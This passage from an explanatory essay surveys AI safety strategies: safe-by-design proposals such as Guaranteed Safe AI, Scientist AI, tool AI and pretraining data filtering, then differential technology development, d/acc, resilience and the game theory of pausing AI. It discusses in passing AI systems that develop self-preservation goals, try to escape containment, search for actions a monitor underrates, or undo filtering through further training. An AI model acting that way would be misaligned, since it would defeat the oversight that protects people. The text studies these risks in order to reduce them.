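The authors agree on how to classify the sealed environment and largely agree on learning human values, but they classify the oracle differently because they look at different features. Bostrom looks at its goal, which is only to answer correctly. Sotala and Yampolskiy count it as internal because it is an oracle by design. Barrett and Baum count it as containment because software that can only answer questions has fewer ways to gain power.

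Human enhancement changes category for a different reason. Bostrom had in mind a person who becomes the superintelligence, so the person's motives are what matter. The other authors were thinking of enhanced people who could keep up with an AI and stop it from taking over.

The oracle shows that a safe design can consist largely of restrictions. It also shows why developers who call a system safe by design should explain what the safety depends on. If an oracle is meant to be safe because its only goal is to answer questions, faulty training could make it unsafe. If it is meant to be safe because it can only produce text, it could still do harm by persuading a reader to act.

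### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed the most demanding kind of safety by design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to have a mathematical argument that a system will stay within stated limits before anyone relies on it. Engineers already use proofs in this way for some railway-signalling software. The proposal has three parts, which a system that manages an electricity grid can illustrate:

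- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. For the grid, it would cover power stations, cables, demand and weather, including how uncertain each is.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It might require the grid's frequency to stay within a certain range.
- The **verifier** provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof might show only that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

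Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could therefore design the grid's controller and write the proof, and a small, simple program could check it. People would have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI.

The main doubt is whether anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can describe things like the human body precisely enough for a proof to guarantee what will happen to them. Cryptography somewhat supports this doubt. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that attackers have defeated versions of communication protocols that mathematicians had proved secure. The proofs were correct, but some of their assumptions did not match how people used the protocols.

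Supporters reply that the world model does not have to be exact. It can include many possible accounts of the world, and the verifier can check that the system is safe under all the plausible ones. Developers can also monitor the system and switch to a simple backup if events depart from the model. They can begin with limited tasks and use AI to help write the models and proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme.

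This reply is convincing for a power grid, where engineers already have good models and know what counts as failure. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because the harm depends on what those people do next, and nobody has a formula for harm that covers that.

Barrett and Baum observed that requiring a proof before launching an AI could also delay the launch, while training the AI towards good goals as it develops could allow an earlier one. A developer in a race might therefore skip the proof unless a regulator or customer insisted on it.

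### Scientist AI

Most AI developers are building agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues argue that very capable agents may develop goals their developers did not intend, including self-preservation. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it.

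It would have two main parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system would not simply choose the theory that fits best. It would consider many theories and give each one a weight according to how probable it is:

*P*(answer | data) = Σ *P*(answer | theory) × *P*(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will cause serious harm. One theory, with a probability of 90 percent, gives a 1 percent chance of harm. Another, with a probability of 10 percent, gives a 50 percent chance. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 percent. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate 1 percent and miss most of the risk.

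An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes and lies. The Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as evidence only that someone wrote it, and look for an explanation of why they did. The sentence might be true, or the writer might have wanted something. This is meant to let the AI learn what people know without copying their motives.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to turn this design into working systems. The theoretical case is strongest for a system with unlimited computing power, which could weigh all the theories correctly. A real neural network would only approximate this, so LawZero has to show that the errors stay small, even on unusual questions.

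The most serious practical doubt is that people want agents, so many owners of oracles would have a reason to convert them. A system that can accurately predict the results of any action is easy to turn into an agent, because another program can ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then take that action. Sotala and Yampolskiy made this objection to oracles and concluded that oracles could not solve the problem alone.

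Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI could make other people's agents safer. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Companies could then keep their agents. They could also use the Scientist AI for scientific research, one of the main benefits people hope to get from agents.

This would be useful, but the threshold would have to be very low. If the Scientist AI blocked any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and agents took a million actions just under that threshold, about 100 of them would still cause serious harm. An agent might also search for actions whose danger the Scientist AI underestimated. In this role, the Scientist AI would limit the agent from outside, so a system that is safe by design would improve the limits on other systems without removing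 the need for them.

### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, reinterpreted the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is a system's ability to act on its own for long periods, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high levels of all three. He wants developers to build "tool AI" that leaves out at least one.

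For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but works in a narrow field and does not act on its own. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. A general question-answering system can be a tool if people decide what to do with its answers. Tool AI is a broader category than Scientist AI because a narrow tool may be autonomous.

The case for tools is that they could provide many of the benefits people want from AI without a system that could replace or overpower humans. The main doubt is whether they will remain tools or be turned into agents. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will usually outperform tools, because they can act without waiting for a person to approve each step and can choose what to learn next. If so, a company that keeps a person in charge may lose to competitors that do not.

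There were already signs of this when Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey. Trading programs made decisions in fractions of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve them. Sotala and Yampolskiy also discussed APACHE, a program that advised doctors. As doctors came to trust it, they could start following its recommendations automatically and find them difficult to challenge. The program would then in effect be making the decisions, even though a person was nominally in charge.

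Frontier models have since become more autonomous, and companies sell this as an advantage. Aguirre replies that law can change what is profitable. He would cap the computing power that developers use and make them liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. A tool would then be cheaper to build and insure than an agent. This could work if governments enforced it, but it means that tool AI depends on outside limits on developers, because the design is easy to change.

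### Building safety in during pretraining

Developers usually make a language model safer after pretraining, when it has already learned from dangerous and unpleasant text. Researchers have recently tested whether it is better to change the pretraining text instead.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They searched the training text for suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to examine the flagged documents. They trained several models on filtered or unfiltered text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computing power.

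Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subject and left their scores on unrelated tests about the same. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining.

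This is strong evidence that leaving knowledge out of a model is more durable than teaching the model to withhold it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a filtered model might be much less safe with an open search tool than without one. In Bostrom's terms, filtering is a form of stunting, and it does not improve the model's goals.

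Bostrom worried that a strong AI could infer what its developers had hidden from it. Rathi and Radford tested a related question in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. These models were far smaller than frontier models, so the result does not show what a system capable of original research could work out.

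In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried to teach good behaviour as well as remove bad material. They made four changes:

- They trained a classifier to separate safe text from unsafe text.
- They rewrote some unsafe text to put it in a safer context.
- They added examples of refusals, with moral explanations for them.
- They tagged harmful passages during training, so that they could later steer the model away from producing similar text.

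In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the method cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers on standard tests from 38.8 percent to 8.4 percent, with no loss of general performance. That is a large improvement for a small model, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded, which would not be much of an obstacle to someone who can try many times.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to motivation. Much writing about AI describes machines that deceive or attack their makers, and the researchers suspected that models learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of artificial text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding text about bad behaviour made the models choose misaligned actions more often, and adding text about good behaviour reduced the misalignment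 score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The experiment shows that pretraining can shape how a model describes and chooses its behaviour, and that later training does not fully erase this effect. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because the models answered questions about imagined situations. A model can learn which answer a good AI would give without having a stable goal of being good. The same doubt applies to most tests of behaviour, but it matters more here because the training text describes the behaviour that the tests measure.

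### Whether outside limits are still necessary

If Barrett and Baum are right about the structure of the risk, a system designed to have reliably safe goals would not cause a catastrophe even without outside limits. None of the designs described here is that reliable yet, so it still matters how much protection outside limits add.

Suppose the other four conditions in the fault tree hold. The risk is then the probability that the AI's goals are unsafe, multiplied by the probability that containment fails *when its goals are unsafe*. Tests on cooperative systems can underestimate the second probability, because an AI with unsafe goals may try to escape, which a cooperative one would not. Say the probability of unsafe goals is 20 percent, and containment fails in 10 percent of tests on cooperative systems. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 2 percent, but if containment fails 90 percent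 of the time against an AI with unsafe goals, the risk is 18 percent.

In this example, halving the chance of unsafe goals would lower the risk to 9 percent. Containment that failed only half the time would lower it to 10 percent. Both improvements are valuable, and together they would lower the risk to 5 percent. As an AI becomes more capable, however, the chance that it can defeat containment approaches 100 percent, so the total risk approaches the chance that its goals are unsafe. Outside limits are therefore most useful for systems that people can still contain, including those on which researchers test new designs, but they cannot replace safe design for a superintelligence.

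Even a perfect design would protect people only from the systems that used it. Sotala and Yampolskiy stressed that nearly all AGIs have to be either safe or unable to do great harm, so making some of them safe is not enough. The owner of a safe system might also remove its safety features or give it the knowledge that its developers had filtered out. Protecting people from a careless rival's system requires either rules that bind the rival too or defences that are ready before that system is.

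## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A rule that binds a careless rival delays the dangerous technology, and a programme that builds defences makes protection available sooner. Either can make the protection arrive before the dangerous technology. If only the order of arrival matters, people can restrict or build, whichever costs less.

### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He started from the view that nobody could prevent a technology with large commercial potential while many states act independently, especially if making it takes no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, because a few illegal sales of ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage. But a single release of a self-copying nanobot could be fatal.

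Governments can influence how fast and in what order technologies develop. Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, particularly any that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country made it.

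The principle can justify severe restrictions. Bostrom imagined a laboratory that builds an assembler, a machine able to construct almost anything atom by atom, before anyone has a defence against self-copying robots. He wanted countries to limit and monitor the use of assemblers until constructive work produced a defence. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should use force.

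In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thought Bostrom too dismissive of ordinary bans. He compared them to locks, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still useful. Nielsen also doubted that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. For example, opponents of nuclear power made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that companies may have given up on them, even though no law banned them.

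Bostrom, like Yudkowsky the year before, wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, so he put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it this way. He points out that a superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that Bostrom's case for hurrying would not apply if governments delayed nanotechnology and synthetic biology as well as advanced AI, because people would not have to face those technologies without an AI's help. Coordinating all these delays may be too difficult. Even if it is, the paper argues, an extra year before superintelligence might reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of the technologies ahead. The paper does not extend this argument to delays of centuries, during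 which the other technologies would arrive anyway.

### Four classes of technology

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the principle for governments, companies and research funders. They took climate policy as their model, since governments have reduced emissions partly by bringing forward cleaner energy sources.

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four classes of technology. For example, a coal-fired power station is a risk-increasing technology. Equipment that captures its carbon dioxide is a safety technology, because it modifies the power station. A sea wall is a defensive technology, because it reduces the harm from climate change without changing the power station. A wind farm is a substitute technology, because it provides a similar benefit with less risk.

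A capable AI agent that can break into computer networks would be a risk-increasing technology. Training it to refuse such work is a safety technology, and software that repairs the networks is a defensive one. A narrow tool that does the agent's useful work without its autonomy is a substitute. The last three classes are all things to build, so constructive work under this principle can take several forms. The choice among them matters because a defensive technology can protect people even from a system whose owner doesn't care about safety.

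The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gives the method a less technical name and makes more modest claims for it, describing it as one way to generate options that governments should then examine in other ways too.

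### A model with numbers

Invented numbers make it possible to compare policies. Suppose AI capability and society's protection against it both start at zero, and capability grows by 10 units a year while protection grows by 6. After five years, capability is 50 and protection is 30, a gap of 20.

| Policy | Capability after five years | Protection after five years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 30 | 20 |
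| Slow capability to 8 a year | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Raise protection to 8 a year | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Raise protection to 8 a year, with spillover | 55 | 40 | 15 |

Slowing capability and raising protection close the gap equally, but society ends with a capability of 40 in the first case and 50 in the second. If capability brings benefits and only the gap brings danger, raising protection is better, provided it doesn't take too many resources.

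The last row adds capability spillover, which is the extent to which safety work also makes AI more capable. Each extra unit of protection adds half a unit of capability, so raising protection by 10 units closes the gap by only 5. In general, if each extra unit of protection adds *s* units of capability, it closes the gap by 1 − *s*, and if *s* is above 1, safety work would widen the gap.

More safety work can make up for the spillover. If protection grew by 10 a year, it would reach 50 after five years and capability would reach 60, so the gap would again be 10. But this takes twice as much extra protection and leaves people with a more powerful technology than if they had done nothing.

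In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could separate technologies in this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his view that the parts of technology are "so intertwined" that only stopping all technological progress would work in the long run. He thought attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade. In the model, that corresponds to a high *s* and a temporary slowdown. But the table covers only half a decade, so even a temporary separation could be valuable if protection caught up in the meantime.

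### What the numbers leave out

The table compares policies on the same date. Slowing down compares less well when the policies are judged at the same level of capability. If capability grows by 8 units a year, it takes 6.25 years to reach 50. Protection is then 37.5, so the gap is 12.5, compared with 10 under the policy that raises protection.

The table also leaves out how long people live with danger. Suppose we measure exposure by multiplying the average gap by the number of years it takes capability to reach 50. At full speed, the average gap is 10 over 5 years, so exposure is 50. With the slowdown, the average gap is 6.25 over 6.25 years, which lowers exposure to about 39.

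If protection grows by only 2 a year, the slowdown instead raises exposure from 100 to about 117, because people spend longer in danger and gain little protection from the extra time. Slowing capability growth to 2 a year would keep the gap at zero, but capability would then take 25 years to reach 50.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds a similar effect in a much more detailed model. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the paper's main estimate, a rule that puts a ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. The exact figure depends partly on how the paper scales the dangers, so it matters less than the general result that a slowdown can increase risk when little useful safety research accompanies it.

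The simple model also assumes that slowing capability has no effect on protection. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons to expect that slowing helps. While a technology is still in limited use, people can learn whether it is harmful, and they have time to pass laws or invent remedies. The paper's model assumes that a harmful technology can become safe over time, and that this gets no easier, and perhaps harder, as use grows. Under these assumptions, the best policy is a speed limit that changes with what people learn. Slowing capability can also delay protection, if researchers need access to more capable systems to discover how to protect people from them.

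Straight-line growth is another simplification. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explained why the shape of the curve affects who holds power. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that is twice as powerful as its rival stays twice as powerful. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a larger one. Whoever makes a single breakthrough could then find all the other improvements before anyone else. The model represents society's capability as a single number, so it cannot show whether one company or many hold that capability.

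### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin made the distribution of power central to his version of differential development. In November 2023, he published *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted people to be selective about which technologies they accelerate. He called his position d/acc, where the *d* stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

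Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained the position by removing one part at a time. Decentralised acceleration without a preference for defence leaves the world in constant danger because attack is easy, and somebody may offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently. If defence is under central control, the centre can be wrong or can itself cause the danger. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepted that slowing down has worked in some areas, including nuclear non-proliferation so far, but did not think it could work forever.

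He illustrated the approach with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Open-source instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks, but most people rely on cleaner air and pocket testers that warn them when the virus is present. None of these measures has to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filtering halves that to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut it by another 40 percent, each infected person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. This kind of defence works against both accidents and attacks because no authority has to identify in advance who might release a virus.

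The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who argued that superintelligence might arrive in six years while defences like these might take fifty. He admitted that his first essay had offered little to slow dangerous AI beyond vague appeals, and he then considered which restrictions he could support.

Buterin worried that lawmakers tend to write rules for the technology of the moment. California's bill SB-1047, for example, applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon reported training a leading model for about $6 million. He also worried that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

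His first choice was liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. Holding users liable would encourage developers to sell systems that users can control. Because some users could never pay for a catastrophe, he also thought it reasonable to hold developers and the companies that offer AI as a service liable. His most distinctive suggestion was to make owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking it. The owner of a badly protected data centre or laboratory would then have a reason to secure it. This rule would not forbid any AI work, and it would be worthwhile only if owners built defences in response.

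If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He has kept to this position. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that he opposed Senator Sanders's call to stop building AI data centres and said the ability to make such a cut would be better. He was also concerned that a halt would hurt small, decentralised data centres.

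The argument for waiting depends on how people behave in an emergency. In the simple model, a two-year stop has the same effect whenever it happens. If it begins after five years and protection keeps growing by 6 a year, the gap falls from 20 to 8. Buterin expects a stop during an emergency to achieve much more, because he thinks one year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. If the emergency raised the growth of protection to just 10 a year, the gap would close. But a late stop is useful only if people recognise the critical moment before it has passed, and Buterin relies on warning signs for this.

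In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that Buterin's stance was not simply "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". By 2025, it had become a mix of constructive measures and restrictive ones held in reserve.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of the restrictive approach. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares two policies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licensing or a ban on publishing models. Resilience strengthens society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whoever has the technology.

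They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. Nonproliferation would also concentrate AI in a few companies. If thousands of products depended on one company's model, a flaw in it would affect them all, whereas a greater variety of models would limit the damage.

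Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A salesperson and a fraudster may send the same persuasive email, so the AI that writes it cannot distinguish between them. An email filter or a web browser has more evidence of what the fraudster does next, such as sending the same link to thousands of strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want protection where attacks arrive. They note that earlier tools that automatically found software flaws turned out to help defenders, who could use them before releasing their software.

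The measures include funding research on risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Much of this would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be unusually dangerous, which is an important advantage when experts disagree about the danger.

Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor all fear concentrated power, but they disagree about how quickly AI will change society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. That would give defenders time to respond. Buterin takes seriously the possibility that defenders will have only a few years, so he also wants a way to slow AI development in an emergency. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses is good evidence about AI's economic effects but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for customers.

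### Whether people can build the right defences in time

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) uses fire safety to show that resilience is promising but expensive. People make buildings safe, with better materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than making matches safe. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen thinks protection against advanced AI would need similar changes to the world outside the AI.

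Nielsen agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that safeguards inside a model are fragile. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and other complex organisms out of the training data of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes. The model then performed very badly when asked to generate viruses that infect humans. But the institute published the model and its training code, and its researchers warned that further training might undo the protection. Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would. Companies that develop gene therapies have a good reason to do such training, because they need viruses that can enter human cells and avoid the immune system.

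This example is also a problem for the idea of sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones. Someone who understands how to make a virus less deadly has usually also learned how to make it deadlier. Nielsen concludes that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world is dual-use. If he is right, governments can favour a particular vaccine or sensor, but they cannot deepen our understanding of biology without also making harmful uses possible.

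Even finished products can be hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds defensive but may make a country more willing to attack first because it no longer fears retaliation. A vaccine can support an attack if only the attackers have it. Some people consider climate engineering a protection against global warming, while Bostrom has warned against forms that would let one individual alter the climate. Nielsen found that well-informed people often disagree about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive.

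The principle can still be useful despite these disputes. Nielsen counts fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as clear successes, because engineers already understood the danger. He recommends that funders get independent assessments and repeat them as a technology develops. Funders can follow that advice when considering a tool that repairs software today, but it gives them much less guidance on which basic research will favour defenders in twenty years.

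Defences can also be hard to fund. Nielsen notes that deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, partly because a crash is immediate, visible and expensive for the companies involved. Market incentives reduced harm much less in the case of asbestos, where the harm took decades to appear, and pollution, which mostly hurts people who are not the polluter's customers. He expects many harms from superintelligence to resemble these two. Companies would then underinvest in defence, and governments or donors would have to pay for it, or governments would have to require it.

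Speed may be the hardest problem. A new attack can spread as fast as the technology allows, but many defences require laws, budgets and changes to buildings. An AI that accelerated science tenfold would not make legislatures ten times faster. Nielsen acknowledges that his diagrams of the race between attack and defence are not rigorous models. AI could also help people design and install defences, but someone who relies on resilience has to explain why it would speed up the slowest part of that work.

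### Harms that leave no time to adapt

Bostrom described the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, representing beneficial technologies, and some have been grey, representing mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

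His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has no effective way to govern itself, and people have very different motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in global output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

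In his best-known example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. A small fraction of people would do it, and no city could adapt to repeated explosions. Other vulnerabilities develop more slowly. If millions of people each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases, societies may have decades to invent substitutes and agree on rules. Resilience is a reasonable response to slow damage, but it would do little against nuclear bombs that anyone could make.

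People can also fail to see a danger coming. Nielsen gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, in which the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 6 because they thought one of the lithium isotopes in it would be inert. Society survived that error and could learn from it, but in Bostrom's worst cases nobody would survive.

Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, and nobody has shown that a black ball exists. Nielsen thinks superintelligence is very likely to find some "recipes for ruin", his phrase for simple, cheap technologies that would end humanity, though he admits that people with other kinds of expertise find this implausible. He prefers to ask *how* vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with its technology and institutions. In 1960, only great powers could plausibly threaten civilisation, and only at great expense. Nielsen argues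 that by 2026 bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups.

The remedies Bostrom considers are also dangerous. Preventing every individual from using an easily made weapon might require constant surveillance, and preventing every state from using one might require a form of world government. The economist Robin Hanson objected that strong global governance could become a single point of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to concentrating AI.

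The assumption that only the gap matters would fail if there were a black ball. Suppose a recipe for ruin becomes available when capability reaches 45, and no defence against it exists. Without a slowdown, that happens after 4.5 years, however much protection people have built against other dangers. Safety work with the spillover in the table would bring it forward to about 4.1 years, while slowing capability growth to 8 a year would postpone it to a little over 5.6 years. The slowdown gains about thirteen months, which would save lives only if people used them to find a defence or agree on a lasting restriction.

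## Slowing, pausing and approving development

Most restrictive measures aim to gain time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues for them without assuming that AI development should stop for good. Safety research takes time, and if developers build a dangerous system before they know how to make it safe, people could lose control of it and die. Anyone who thinks this could happen but rules out slowing down has no plan for the cases in which only more time would help. Carlsmith therefore wants people to prepare the option of restraint, which he calls "building the brakes".

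### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, names three abilities that people need if they are to develop AI safely:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

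In Carlsmith's model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates the frontier and the end of the range, and restraint keeps the developer from moving its frontier past that end. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave in which patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to find it, and the patience to stand still until it has melted.

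In this model, restraint never extends the safety range, so even the strongest argument for restriction depends on someone doing constructive work in the meantime.

Delay also does harm, because people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and Bostrom has modelled the best time to launch one on that basis. Carlsmith roughly estimates that an average person has a 0.75 percent chance of dying each year, and that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI is 0.1 percent. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily do that, but that decades might not. By the same reasoning, he thinks a pause should end once another year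 would add more risk than it removes, and he criticises people who would continue it until someone proves that AI is safe.

A single developer can hold back in two ways, neither of which needs anyone else's consent. It can "burn a lead", which means using the time it is ahead of its rivals to work on safety. It can also drop out of the race, accepting that it will fall behind, and perhaps publish safety research that others can use. But a four-month lead allows only four months of this safety work, and dropping out does little about the danger from developers that carry on.

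Collective restraint deals with this by slowing several developers together, through an agreement among them or through a government. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about restraint between countries, because governments exist partly to solve problems that companies cannot solve separately. The world as a whole has no equivalent body, and he is not sure people should want one.

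A full system of restraint would have to stop dangerous development while allowing safety research and harmless uses of AI. It would also have to approve the next step once a developer has met the safety standard. Shutting everything down achieves only the first of these aims. Carlsmith prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability and that regulators can adjust if projects outside the system are catching up.

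He includes safety research because he doubts that a pause could last for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people are clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use a pause to enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects that biological enhancement would need a pause of more than ten years. What researchers should do during a pause therefore depends partly on how long governments could sustain it.

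Baum (2016), in *On the Promotion Of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, would call most of these rules extrinsic measures, because they constrain researchers or give them incentives whether or not the researchers want to build beneficial AI. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build it. Baum's examples in the 2017 journal version include social norms within AI communities, messages from people whom developers respect, and a stigma against AI that is not beneficial.

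Baum argues that these intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. If researchers see an imposed rule as an attack on their field, they may do only the minimum needed to pass inspection, or move somewhere without the rule. This matters most for rules about algorithms, because an inspector can count chips without much help but usually learns about a new training method only if someone who knows it is willing to explain it.

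### Whether rivals have to race

People often describe the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If AI development has this structure, restraint will fail unless somebody enforces it.

Carlsmith gives an example in which it does not. Suppose country A believes the risk of extinction is 50 percent if A builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival B does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. To compare A's choices, we also need to know how much A values each future in which people survive. Carlsmith leaves these values open, so the ones here are invented. Extinction is worth 0 to A, a world that A leads is worth 100, one that B leads is worth 40, and one that neither dominates is worth 70. If both rush, each has an equal chance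 of finishing first.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 63 | 16 |
| **A rushes** | 50 | 33 |

The numbers are A's expected values. For example, if both wait, A has a 90 percent chance of a world worth 70, which comes to 63. If B rushes, A should rush too, because rushing gives A 33 and waiting gives it 16. But if B waits, A should also wait, because rushing would lower A's expected value from 63 to 50.

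This is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will. The two stable outcomes are that both wait or both rush. A has a self-interested reason to wait, since rushing would risk its own people's lives.

With these values, A should wait only if it thinks B is more than about 57 percent likely to wait. Inspections can therefore be useful even if they cannot force B to do anything, because they may raise A's confidence above that level. Public predictions that B is certain to cheat can lower that confidence, and Carlsmith warns that they can be self-fulfilling.

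The result also depends on how much A fears a world led by B. If we keep the value of a shared world halfway between that of a world led by A and one led by B, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when A values B's world at less than a ninth of its own. Someone who considers domination by the rival almost as bad as extinction will therefore want to rush even if the rival waits. But two simultaneous rushes may be more dangerous than one, since either side could make the fatal mistake. If rushing together raised the risk of extinction above about 77 percent, and the survivors' world were worth 70 on average, A should wait whatever B did.

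Carlsmith does not claim that the United States and China are in a stag hunt. Leaders may misjudge the risks, and one who thinks superintelligence is safe will rush to build it and see no reason to sign an agreement. The example shows that evidence about the danger can change what rivals do, even if it doesn't make them like each other more.

### How long a compute limit holds

Most plans for collective restraint limit computing power, and such a limit weakens as algorithms improve.

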